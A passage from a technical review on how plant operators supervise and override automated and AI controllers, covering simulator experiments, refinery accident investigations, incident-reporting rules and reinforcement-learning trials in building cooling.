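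The researchers had taught everyone to pick one equipment area, look at the pattern of its alarms and then acknowledge them together. Operators who did this scored higher, especially with the time-based overview. But many went back to working through a single list, as they did at their own consoles, and so did not use the new overviews. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports that some thought they were doing better that way because they did not know which alarms they had missed. The training had given them no feedback on their performance. Sasol then installed the time-based display in a control room for three months. All the operators at one console and half at the other chose to use it, which shows they liked it but not that they handled real upsets better.

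Professionals can also compensate for a poor display. In *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display*, six two-person crews of nuclear operators worked with eight alarm designs, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one. The crews adapted to each design by changing how they looked for information, and the designs affected their opinions more than their performance. With only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

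Redesigning the whole set of operating displays seems to help more. In 2004 the ASM Consortium and NOVA Chemicals gave operators of similar experience the same simulated malfunctions on two ethylene plants. Operators with redesigned displays, which showed more views at once and had built-in trend graphs, resolved 96 per cent of the malfunctions and took 10.6 minutes on average. Those with traditional displays resolved 70 per cent and took 18.1 minutes.

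### An AI aid in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed experiment on AI advice for process operators, which used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The researchers divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. The second also had alarm prioritisation, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added an AI aid.

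Each person faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow by hand before the falling pressure let in air, which could form a flammable mixture. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly. The third was a cooling fault that only a worker in the plant could repair. The control-room operator had to handle an alarm flood while keeping the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

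The AI aid used a probabilistic model built from the plant's physical equations. It suspected a fault when a set of readings e₁ to eₙ was less likely to occur together than if the readings were independent:

conflict = log [P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ)] > 0

Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic 90 per cent of the time, the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, and both are true 1 per cent of the time. The ratio 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.01 is 4.5. Its logarithm is positive, so the model searches for a fault that could explain the readings. It then compares the expected costs of possible actions over the next ten minutes and recommends a range, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. A reinforcement-learning policy suggests an exact value, such as 5.6, and the operator sees it only if it is within that range.

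The averages for the third and fourth groups, in seconds, were:

| Fault and measure | Without AI aid | With AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control: switch valve to manual | 276 | 107 |
| Nitrogen supply: switch valve to manual | 267 | 63 |
| Nitrogen supply: switch to backup | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling fault: time before losing control of temperature | 788 | 680 |

Switching the valve to manual is an override, so the first two rows measure how quickly people took over from a failed controller. The aid saved more than two and a half minutes in both scenarios, probably in large part because it could report a fault before the alarm sounded. It did not significantly change the share of people who failed to prevent a shutdown in either scenario.

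In the last row, a longer time is better. People with the aid lost control sooner, although the difference could be chance. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, also observed that recovering the plant and following the aid's exact values became difficult in the flood. Alarm prioritisation, a much simpler tool, did help there, where the second group kept control for longer than the first and made fewer errors. The paper lists nearly 100 statistical tests, of which about five would look significant by chance, so the few benefits of on-screen procedures are doubtful. The time savings from the AI aid are too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

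The aid may also have left people less aware of the plant. Abbas and colleagues compared the groups with and without AI, 47 people in all, and found lower awareness in the AI group. Eye tracking showed that this group looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures. Some people relied only on the suggestions, while others checked them against the procedures. But awareness scores tended to be higher when there were more alarms, so the AI group may have scored lower partly because its scenarios had fewer of them.

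Abbas and colleagues also rated overall performance higher without AI, which conflicts with what Amazu and colleagues found. Abbas and colleagues based this rating on recovery time, yet they report that people recovered faster with AI. A reversed rating scale could explain the contradiction. The time measurements are easier to interpret, so they are better evidence.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed stress in 41 of the participants. People with the aid had smaller pupils, which the researchers took as a sign of lower mental load. But pupils also respond to brightness, and the groups looked at different parts of the screen. The analysis also counted each person's scenarios as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Pulse, skin temperature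 and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. These papers all use data from the same experiment, so their agreement does not count as replication. A separate experiment with 32 graduate students, which Abbas and colleagues cite, found that an aid for choosing nuclear procedures cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

In the formaldehyde experiment, the researchers treated the aid's advice as optimal and counted departures from it as human error. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people act on good advice, but it did not test whether they would reject bad advice, which is the purpose of an override.

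There is even less evidence on language-model assistants. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) gave GPT-4o sensor readings and operating limits from a reactor testbed. The model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, and warned the operator. The researchers say the assistant reduces mental load, but they validated its answers rather than measuring operators' performance. Vyas and Mercangöz tested how agents handle faults, not whether a person can supervise them.

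### Displays that explain an MPC

An operator who sees an MPC lower the reflux may not be able to tell whether it is responding to a bad estimate or avoiding a limit it predicts the column will reach in half an hour. The operator should override the controller if the estimate is bad, but if the controller is avoiding a limit, overriding it may push the column to that limit.

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied what operators need to know to supervise an MPC. They found that existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not support monitoring or diagnosis well. They redesigned the display to help operators monitor, understand and adjust the controller. They argue that such a display can improve understanding, but the paper is a design case study and does not show that operators intervened better with it.

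Later work has a similar gap. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* presents tools that show how an MPC's limits affect its behaviour, and compares the tools with current methods on industrial examples. They are meant for diagnosing a problematic controller, which usually allows more time than an operator has in an upset.

A useful experiment would have operators supervise an MPC that is sometimes right and sometimes acting on a faulty soft sensor, with and without the explanation, and count how often they override it in each case. A good display would reduce overrides only when the MPC is right. One that merely persuaded operators to trust the MPC would also reduce overrides when the sensor is faulty.

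### Wrong advice and false alarms

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the effect of bad advice in a process-control simulation with 24 participants. An aid diagnosed faults correctly for a long time and then gave a false diagnosis. Participants generally checked too little of the available information before acting on the aid's advice, and those who checked least tended to follow the false diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked more, though not always enough. A plant could cheaply give its operators similar experience by including wrong soft-sensor estimates in simulator training.

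People can also rely on an aid too little. A 2007 meta-analysis of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon found that an imperfect diagnostic aid was worse than none if it was right less than about 70 per cent of the time. Many monitoring alarms would be right far less often. An alarm on every high T² value would sound by chance about 86 times a month. If the plant has one real fault a month, an operator who ignores every T² alarm will be right 86 times out of 87, so it is unfair to blame the operator for missing the real fault.

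Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. More automation improved performance in normal operation but made it worse when the automation failed. The loss was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. By this account, operators would cope better with a wrong estimate shown on a screen than with the same estimate used by an MPC.

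Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such data apply to complex workplaces. In their full-scale simulator experiment with licensed nuclear operators, published in 2020, they did not find the expected trade-off. Professionals may have enough training and information to stay involved, so the size of the effect in a refinery remains uncertain. Bahner's result is harder to dismiss because it requires only that a person has limited time and an aid that is usually right.

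### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge saw problems with both monitoring an automated plant and taking over from the automation. People cannot keep close watch for long on a process where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of the plant's current state, which takes time to acquire. The plant is also likely to be behaving unusually when the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than in ordinary manual control. If a computer makes decisions by weighing more information than a person can follow, the operator cannot check each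 decision in time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they learned by running it manually, which their successors will never have done.

Process engineers have seen some of this with MPC. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* said that operators "easily and quickly lose the feeling" for how far to move each variable once the MPC is off. The claim is based on experience rather than measurement, but arithmetic makes it plausible. An MPC with a service factor of 98 per cent is off for about 175 hours a year. If five crews share those hours, each gets about 35 hours of practice, and a more reliable controller would leave less. The practitioner recommends realistic training simulators but says that most users find them too expensive.

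The argument applies less to a plant with a good fallback. When an operator switches off an MPC, the PID loops usually keep the column steady at the last setpoints, so nobody has to control every valve by hand. Operators still need to know whether those setpoints are safe. Scheduling periods without the MPC can preserve more of their skill, but the plant loses some production.

### From the simulator to a real shift

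In the pipeline experiments, students and professionals performed about equally at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Experiments with students therefore probably underestimate how well professionals handle a flood of alarms. They are weaker evidence of whether professionals would notice when an aid is wrong, since experience may make people either more alert to its errors or more used to trusting it.

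The short duration of the experiments probably biases the results the other way. The formaldehyde scenarios lasted 15 to 18 minutes, and the fault began after one minute. Participants knew that something would go wrong and had nothing else to do. A real operator may see no serious fault for months and may be on the phone when one begins. In another simulated nuclear control room, 36 people waited for one alarm during a four-hour session, which is still short compared with a year of uneventful shifts. The length of the quiet period affected how well they responded, and they did better without distractions.

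Small groups also cannot establish high reliability. Even if all 23 people in a group made the correct override, the true failure rate could be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the result would not rule out HSE's typical figure of one failure in ten.

### How quickly a person can override

These averages give a rough idea of how much time people need, although they come from different simulators:

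| Task | Participants | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Handle one alarm, with no other work | Professionals | 19–26 seconds |
| Take over from a failed controller, with a correct AI aid | Mostly students | 1–2 minutes |
| Take over from a failed controller, without the aid | Mostly students | About 4½ minutes |
| Resolve a plant malfunction | Professionals | 11–18 minutes |

Many people take longer than the average, and a real shift has more distractions than an experiment. A plant should therefore rely on an automatic trip, rather than an operator's override, for anything that becomes dangerous within a few minutes. An operator who has 20 to 30 minutes, a clear alarm and a simple action to take, such as switching to a PID loop, is a useful safeguard but will still sometimes fail. Limits on an MPC's moves can provide that much time, but only if the operator notices the error soon after it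 begins. During an alarm flood, a plant should not count on an operator to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, even with an AI aid.

The time also starts only when the operator has a sign that something is wrong. If a soft sensor gradually develops a bias and the MPC holds the sensor's estimate on target, the screen looks normal. The operator has no reason to intervene until laboratory results show the error, which can take ten days or more.

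## Incident investigations and incident records

Experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens when a screen looks normal for hours while the plant is in danger. Accident investigators can reconstruct such periods from stored data and compare what the operators saw with what was in the vessels. In three of the accidents below, operators relied on a false reading while a vessel overfilled. In the fourth, thousands of alarms obscured the warning signs.

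### Texaco Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm upset several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff kept the catalytic cracking unit running. For several hours, liquid flowed into one of its distillation columns but could not leave. The outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The column overflowed into the flare system, which burns waste gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

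In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms. Professionals in the experiments on alarm rates needed up to 26 seconds per alarm. At that rate, two people working separately would need about an hour to handle them all. Priorities did not help the operators choose which to handle first, because nearly nine in ten of the system's alarms were high priority.

The operators could have found the problem with a material balance, which compares the flow into a vessel with the flow out of it to show how much is building up inside. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) on a later accident, explains why they did not. The control system did not calculate a balance, the operators did not know how to, and each screen showed only part of the unit. The outflow reading was also wrong, so a balance for this column alone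 could have misled them. They needed to see that no liquid was reaching the equipment downstream.

HSE recommended overview screens, material balances where appropriate, and an automatic device to stop the feed before a column overfills. It addressed these lessons to the whole UK refining industry, including BP.

### BP Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot tower that splits a petrol-like liquid into a light and a heavy part. Its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. CSB later calculated the true level:

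| Time | Transmitter reading | Level it implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The reading fell because of how the transmitter worked. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged cylinder. Once liquid covers the whole cylinder, more liquid makes no difference, and the reading depends only on density:

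reading ≈ 100 × ρ / ρ_cal

Here ρ is the density of the liquid and ρ_cal is the density technicians calibrated the instrument for. They had used the wrong density, and heating the tower then made the liquid less dense. By this formula, a fall from 97 to 78 per cent means the density dropped by about a fifth, which is plausible for such a liquid heated to about 150 °C.

The day operator saw the level reading fall slowly, as it normally did when the tower warmed up, and thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. In soft-sensor terms, the instrument was outside its operating envelope but still produced believable readings.

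A separate high-level alarm, set at about 78 per cent, should have sounded during the night but had jammed because of worn parts. The operators did not know its setting, so they took its silence as confirmation that the level was fine. Had they known the setting, the silence would have been a warning that at least one of the two instruments was wrong, because a working alarm would have been on if the transmitter's reading of 97 per cent was correct.

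The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years, so the only remaining check was the material balance. At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. Almost nothing was actually leaving, but even the false outflow reading implied that 660 barrels were accumulating every hour. That would raise the level by about 30 feet an hour in a tower that holds about 3,700 barrels. The two flows were on different screens, and the start-up procedure did not explain how to compare them.

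The tower overflowed at 1:14 p.m. Liquid passed through the relief valves and out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded six minutes later. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

An automatic controller might have prevented the accident even with the false reading. The procedure was to keep the outlet valve in automatic with a setpoint of 50 per cent. Because the reading never fell below 78 per cent, the controller would have kept opening the valve. The operator had closed it by hand, partly because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full and partly because crews feared that a low level would starve the furnace of liquid. Crews had started the unit at high levels before, so this override was ordinary practice.

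CSB traced the failed checks to decisions made long before that day. Operators had reported that the transmitter needed repair, but supervisors postponed the work until after the start-up. A supervisor stopped technicians from finishing the alarm tests because there was no time, then initialled the tests as complete. An earlier safety review had concluded that overfilling was not a credible danger because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm, yet nobody put either instrument on the list of critical equipment for maintenance.

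BP also had a computer system for recording when units went outside their operating limits. It had no upper limit for the level in this tower, and nobody had switched on its reports to managers. Most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedure, so the system could have given many warnings.

### Buncefield, 2005

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, Tank 912 began to fill with petrol from a pipeline at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, and the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The tank's three ordinary alarms all used that gauge, so none sounded. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and over 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded soon after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

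The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the joint UK regulator for major hazard sites, explains why the backup also failed. A separate switch at the top of the tank was supposed to close the incoming pipelines automatically. Technicians tested it by moving a lever, which then had to be padlocked in its working position, but the manufacturer had not made this clear. The maintenance contractor thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so a test could leave the switch disabled. Testing had also gone wrong at Texas City, where technicians checked the high-level alarm on the vent drum by pushing its float with a rod, which hid the damage to the float.

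The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, or about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and nobody entered the pattern in the defects log. Each quick repair restored the reading and removed the reason to investigate. The frequent sticking also made the depot more dependent on the switch. Suppose that one sticking in ten goes unnoticed until the tank is full, and that a good switch fails one time in a hundred. A gauge that sticks 50 times a year would then cause about one overflow every 20 years with a good switch, but about five a year with the switch disabled.

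The computer could have detected the stuck gauge without any new instrument. The pipeline was delivering about 550 cubic metres an hour, enough to fill 1.5 per cent of the tank's capacity every ten minutes. An alarm for a constant reading during filling could have given more than two hours' warning, and later versions of the gauging software included such an alarm. It would have needed some care to avoid false alarms, because the level can also stay steady when a tank fills from a pipeline and empties into road tankers at the same time.

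The supervisors had little other information. They had no flow reading for this pipeline and did not know that its flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Their one gauging screen showed tanks in overlapping windows, with Tank 912 at or near the back. The screen also had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. The supervisors knew the system was unreliable. They had brought in an alarm clock to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one supervisor had asked for another backup switch.

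### BP-Husky Toledo, 2022

The refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had already shut down some of its units after a leak on the morning of 20 September 2022. Later that day, an operator opened a valve and sent liquid naphtha, a light petroleum product, into a tower that was handling only vapour. The tower overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the furnaces. A control-room operator told two workers by radio to drain the drum as fast as they could. They opened valves and removed a flange, which released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed both workers, who were brothers.

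Operators in the control room knew that the drum contained liquid but had not identified its source. According to CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the control system recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes. CSB concludes that with fewer alarms, operators might have seen that the tower was overflowing and stopped the flow. But CSB also found that the refinery relied on people to stop an overflow and gave them no procedure for a drum full of liquid. Both would have been problems even with few alarms.

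CSB also criticised the refinery for judging its alarms by a single monthly average. If all 3,712 alarms had come from one console that otherwise had one alarm every 20 minutes, that console would have averaged only 1.35 alarms per ten minutes for the month, below the threshold for what the IChemE Safety Centre calls poor. According to CSB's status summary, the refinery now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly, and reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

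Sites had often had similar warnings before. A different tower at Texas City had overfilled in 1994, with its level reading stuck at 91 per cent. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, a BP tower at Whiting, Indiana, overfilled when a newly installed transmitter failed. The Toledo refinery had an incident in 2019 that CSB considers a missed warning. CSB discussed the link between the two fatal accidents again in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

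### Why soft sensors are missing from the accident record

No official investigation appears to have named a soft sensor, MPC or a learned model as a cause of a plant accident. The known failures involve ordinary instruments, valves, displays and decisions. That absence is mildly reassuring, because soft sensors and MPC have been common for decades, but it is weak evidence that the models are safe.

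Investigators mostly study accidents that killed or injured people or destroyed property, but a wrong composition estimate usually leads to bad product or wasted energy. If the estimate does push a column towards danger, an operator or a trip will normally prevent an accident, so outside investigators have none to examine. The company may record only a trip.

Even after a serious accident, investigators could miss a model's part in it. They can still examine a broken float, but a soft sensor's coefficients may have changed since the accident, and the plant's data historian may have stored only its final estimate. If a poor estimate led an operator to choose a bad setpoint, investigators could reasonably list operator error as the cause.

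Suppose that the 439 soft sensors in the 2009 Japanese survey each ran for ten years and no investigation blamed any of them for an accident. Over those 4,390 sensor-years, the true accident rate could still be as high as one in about 1,460 sensor-years, at 95 per cent confidence. For a plant with 30 sensors, that is one accident in about 49 years. If investigators recognise a soft sensor's role in only one in ten of the accidents to which it contributes, the upper limit for the same plant rises to one accident in about five years. The real rate is probably far lower, but a lack of reports is not enough to establish that.

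The record also covers mostly cases in which people and separate safety systems could limit what the model did, so it offers little guidance on a controller that can make a wider range of changes.

### How the process industry keeps records

The CSB is a federal agency that investigates serious chemical releases but does not enforce the law. US law bars anyone from using its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, so the agency can publish causes without waiting for the courts. In the UK, the Buncefield investigation board published its final report in 2008, but prosecutions were still under way, so the COMAH Competent Authority could not release the full underlying causes until after the sentencing in July 2010. Other users of the same switch had also left the padlock off, so the details mattered to them too.

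Since 2020, a CSB rule has required companies to report a release within eight hours if it causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. They must give the time, place, substance and known harm, but they do not have to say what the instruments showed or whether a model was in use. The CSB has received several hundred reports, far more than it can investigate. In 2025, the White House proposed a fiscal 2026 budget that would close the agency, but Congress decides its funding.

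The European Commission runs eMARS, a database of more than 1,000 major accidents and near misses. EU countries must report accidents that meet thresholds such as one death, six people in hospital for at least a day, or €2 million of damage on the site. They can also submit near misses of technical interest. The public version leaves out site names, which encourages frankness but makes it harder to match an entry with other evidence. Its cause codes group instrument, control and monitoring failures together, so a wrong estimate from a soft sensor would get the same code as a broken thermometer.

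The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, written after CSB recommended such a standard in its Texas City report, also covers smaller events. It has four tiers:

| Tier | What it counts | A soft-sensor example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious harm or above a high threshold | A wrong estimate leads to a large fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser harm or above a lower threshold | A wrong estimate leads to a small leak |
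| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems, such as a trip or a breach of safe limits | An MPC acts on a bad estimate and causes a trip |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | Nobody has checked the estimate on schedule |

Companies report the first two tiers for comparison across the industry and mostly use the other two internally. Most soft-sensor failures that endangered a plant would fall in Tier 3, where outsiders rarely see them. Many other soft-sensor failures would not count at all, because an error that only spoils a product does not breach a safe limit. Tier 3 also depends on companies setting the right limits. BP's unused system at Texas City would have collected this kind of data, but it had no limit for the level that mattered.

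Large collections of incident records can show patterns that engineers at a single plant would miss. The CSB reports that Henry Kister, a distillation specialist, analysed 900 cases of tower malfunction and found that problems began most often at the base of the tower. Half of the problems at the base involved a high liquid level. An internal study at Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, used 15 years of data and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation. Start-up is also when conditions are most likely to lie outside a soft sensor's training data, but engineers have no comparable public collection of incident records for soft sensors.

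### Duties to report AI incidents

Two recent laws require companies to report serious AI incidents. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | SB 53 |
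|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Supplier | Developer | Developer |
| To whom | National authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Main triggers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same kinds of serious incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk, injury through loss of control or tampering with model weights, or dangerous deception of the developer |
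| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The EU duty fits industrial accidents better because it covers harm to property and the environment, and includes indirect contributions by the AI. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary soft sensor for product quality is not one. The Commission's proposed delay of the high-risk rules would also delay this duty in practice.

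SB 53 would rarely apply to a plant. A soft sensor with three coefficients needs almost no computing to train, so the law would not cover it. A language-model agent built on a frontier model could be covered, but the law counts a risk as catastrophic only above 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from certain kinds of behaviour, such as a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. The Toledo fire killed two people and cost $597 million, so a similar accident caused by an agent would fall below both thresholds. It would probably count only if the authorities regarded the agent's mistake as a loss of control that caused a death, and acting on a bad level reading might not qualify.

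Neither law is likely to produce a useful public record of model failures in plants soon. California keeps individual reports confidential, and the only thing it has to publish is anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Plant accidents that are serious enough will still reach CSB or eMARS, but those reports don't have to mention the AI.

The public AI incident databases rely mainly on the press. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection with more than 1,000 incidents, takes entries from the public and checks them. The OECD's AI incidents monitor finds news articles automatically. Their industrial entries tend to involve robots, such as the one that crushed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 and the one that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in 2018. These accidents with moving machinery show little about learned models that run chemical processes.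 The databases probably miss most failures like a soft sensor that drifts for three weeks and spoils a batch, because these almost never make the news.

### Fields for a record of a model failure

Plants therefore need their own records, detailed enough for an engineer to work out later what went wrong. The control system can fill in most of these fields automatically:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
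| Model version | Coefficients or software version, current bias correction, date of the last change |
| Use | Advisory or closed loop, and whether the plant was starting up, running steadily or shutting down |
| Inputs | Original readings, any substituted values, and the instruments' last calibration dates |
| Envelope status | Input ranges, T² and Q, and their limits at the time |
| Output | Estimates, later reference measurements, and any moves the controller made |
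| Alarms | Which sounded, which operators had shelved, and how many others arrived at the same time |
| Overrides | Who changed what, when and why |
| Times | When the error began, when the data first showed it, when someone noticed, and when the plant was safe |
| Outcome | Harm done, and which safeguard stopped it |
| Cause | The explanation, the evidence for it, and the repair |

For a language-model agent, the inputs also include its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the results of any tools it used. Engineers need the original readings even when the system corrects them, because otherwise a replay would start from altered data.

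Recording the time of each event separately shows where the delay occurred. Suppose a thermometer fails at 2:10 a.m., Q passes its limit at 2:25, the system sends an alert at 3:25, and an operator notices at 9:40, when a laboratory result arrives. The error lasted seven and a half hours, but faster detection software could have shortened it by little more than an hour. Most of the delay came after the alert, so the plant should first find out why nobody acted on it. At Buncefield, by contrast, the system gave no alert, and a check for constant readings would have helped most.

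When drift is slow, engineers often have to estimate when it began, for instance from the last time a CUSUM total was at zero. They should record the earliest and latest plausible times instead of one precise-looking figure. If nobody noticed the error before an accident or a shutdown, they should note that and record the time to detection as a lower bound. At Texas City, the level reading was wrong for more than eight hours, and the operators never found out.

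Staff also have to record failures they fix quickly. The stored data from Buncefield shows the 14 times the gauge stuck, so a program could have counted every flat reading during a fill even when supervisors logged nothing. Supervisors would then only have had to add a short explanation. If a plant punishes people for such entries, they will record fewer failures even though just as many occur.

The plant should also log the total hours each model runs. A model that fails twice in 1,000 hours fails 100 times as often as one that fails twice in 100,000 hours, but a list of incidents would show two failures for each.

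## Trials of learned controllers in working plants

Learned controllers have run in plants for far fewer hours than soft sensors or MPC. Lawrence and colleagues wrote in 2024 that industry had used reinforcement learning only in niche applications. Most of the public evidence comes from a few trials, usually described by the companies that built or bought the controller.

### How a policy learns

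Reinforcement learning treats control as a series of steps. At each step the controller reads the plant's state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. In a cooling plant, the reward can simply be the energy used in the next five minutes, with a minus sign in front. The algorithm looks for actions that make the total reward as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

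A common method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The computer can learn Q by regression on past records, using the rewards that followed each action. The new policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state, its results provide new data, and the cycle repeats. Suppose running a cooling tower's fans harder takes another 20 kW but cuts the chillers' power by 30 kW over the next 15 minutes. Q includes that later saving, so the policy learns to speed up the fans.

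MPC also predicts the results of its moves, but engineers can read its model and limits directly. A neural network that represents Q has thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to anything in the plant, so its designers have to impose limits another way. They can subtract a penalty from the reward when the plant breaks a limit, but the policy may still break the limit if the gain is large enough. Or they can remove forbidden actions before the controller chooses.

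### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its replacement, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions, and the system sent the best permitted actions to the data centre. Official guidance on plant control has since discouraged this arrangement.

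Google deliberately kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings. The system discarded low-confidence actions, and the local control system checked the rest against its own limits. If the controller broke a limit, or an operator wanted to take over, the data centre returned smoothly to its old rules.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 to about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data. But they compared the controller with the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment may explain part of the gain. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water, which shows that the season can affect efficiency.

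### Two buildings on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a much fairer comparison. The researchers worked with Trane, which supplies building controls, to run a similar algorithm on the chillers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

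The AI used about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the saving over a typical building's controls would probably be larger. But the tests ran as the seasons were changing, and the AI saved less in hot weather and at high load, when chillers run close to capacity and leave it fewer choices. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the evidence comes from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

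The AI chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. Every five minutes, the computer generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action limits. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, then predicted the results of each combination. The controller rejected a combination if

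μ + σ > u

where μ is the average prediction for a sensor, σ is the standard deviation among the ten networks and u is the sensor's upper limit. For example, suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.6 and a spread of 0.2 comes to 44.8 and passes. One with an average of 44.4 and a spread of 0.9 comes to 45.3 and fails, although its average prediction is lower.

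The controller usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use from those that passed, again adding a penalty for disagreement. In one decision out of 20, or about 14 times a day, it instead tried a promising combination whose result was uncertain, to learn from it.

This rule resembles the reliance index in chip factories, which compares two models, and it has the same weakness, because ten networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. The margin is also thin. If σ measures the true uncertainty and errors follow a normal distribution, a combination that only just passes will break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of the sensor limits, and in the trial the AI broke them about as often as Trane's controller did. That tolerance is reasonable for chilled water but far too lenient for reactor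 pressure.

The controller predicts and then searches, so it is closer to MPC than many reinforcement-learning policies are. The economics survey does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning, because there is no public proof that it was not predictive control. Either way, people can read the limits on its actions but cannot see why it makes the predictions it does.

### Problems with data and limits in the buildings

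The old controller had rarely varied some of its settings, so at first the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone, without using the actions. Their average error was low, but they were useless for choosing actions. As in the reflux example, a regression on records from one controller gives misleading estimates of the effects of another controller's moves.

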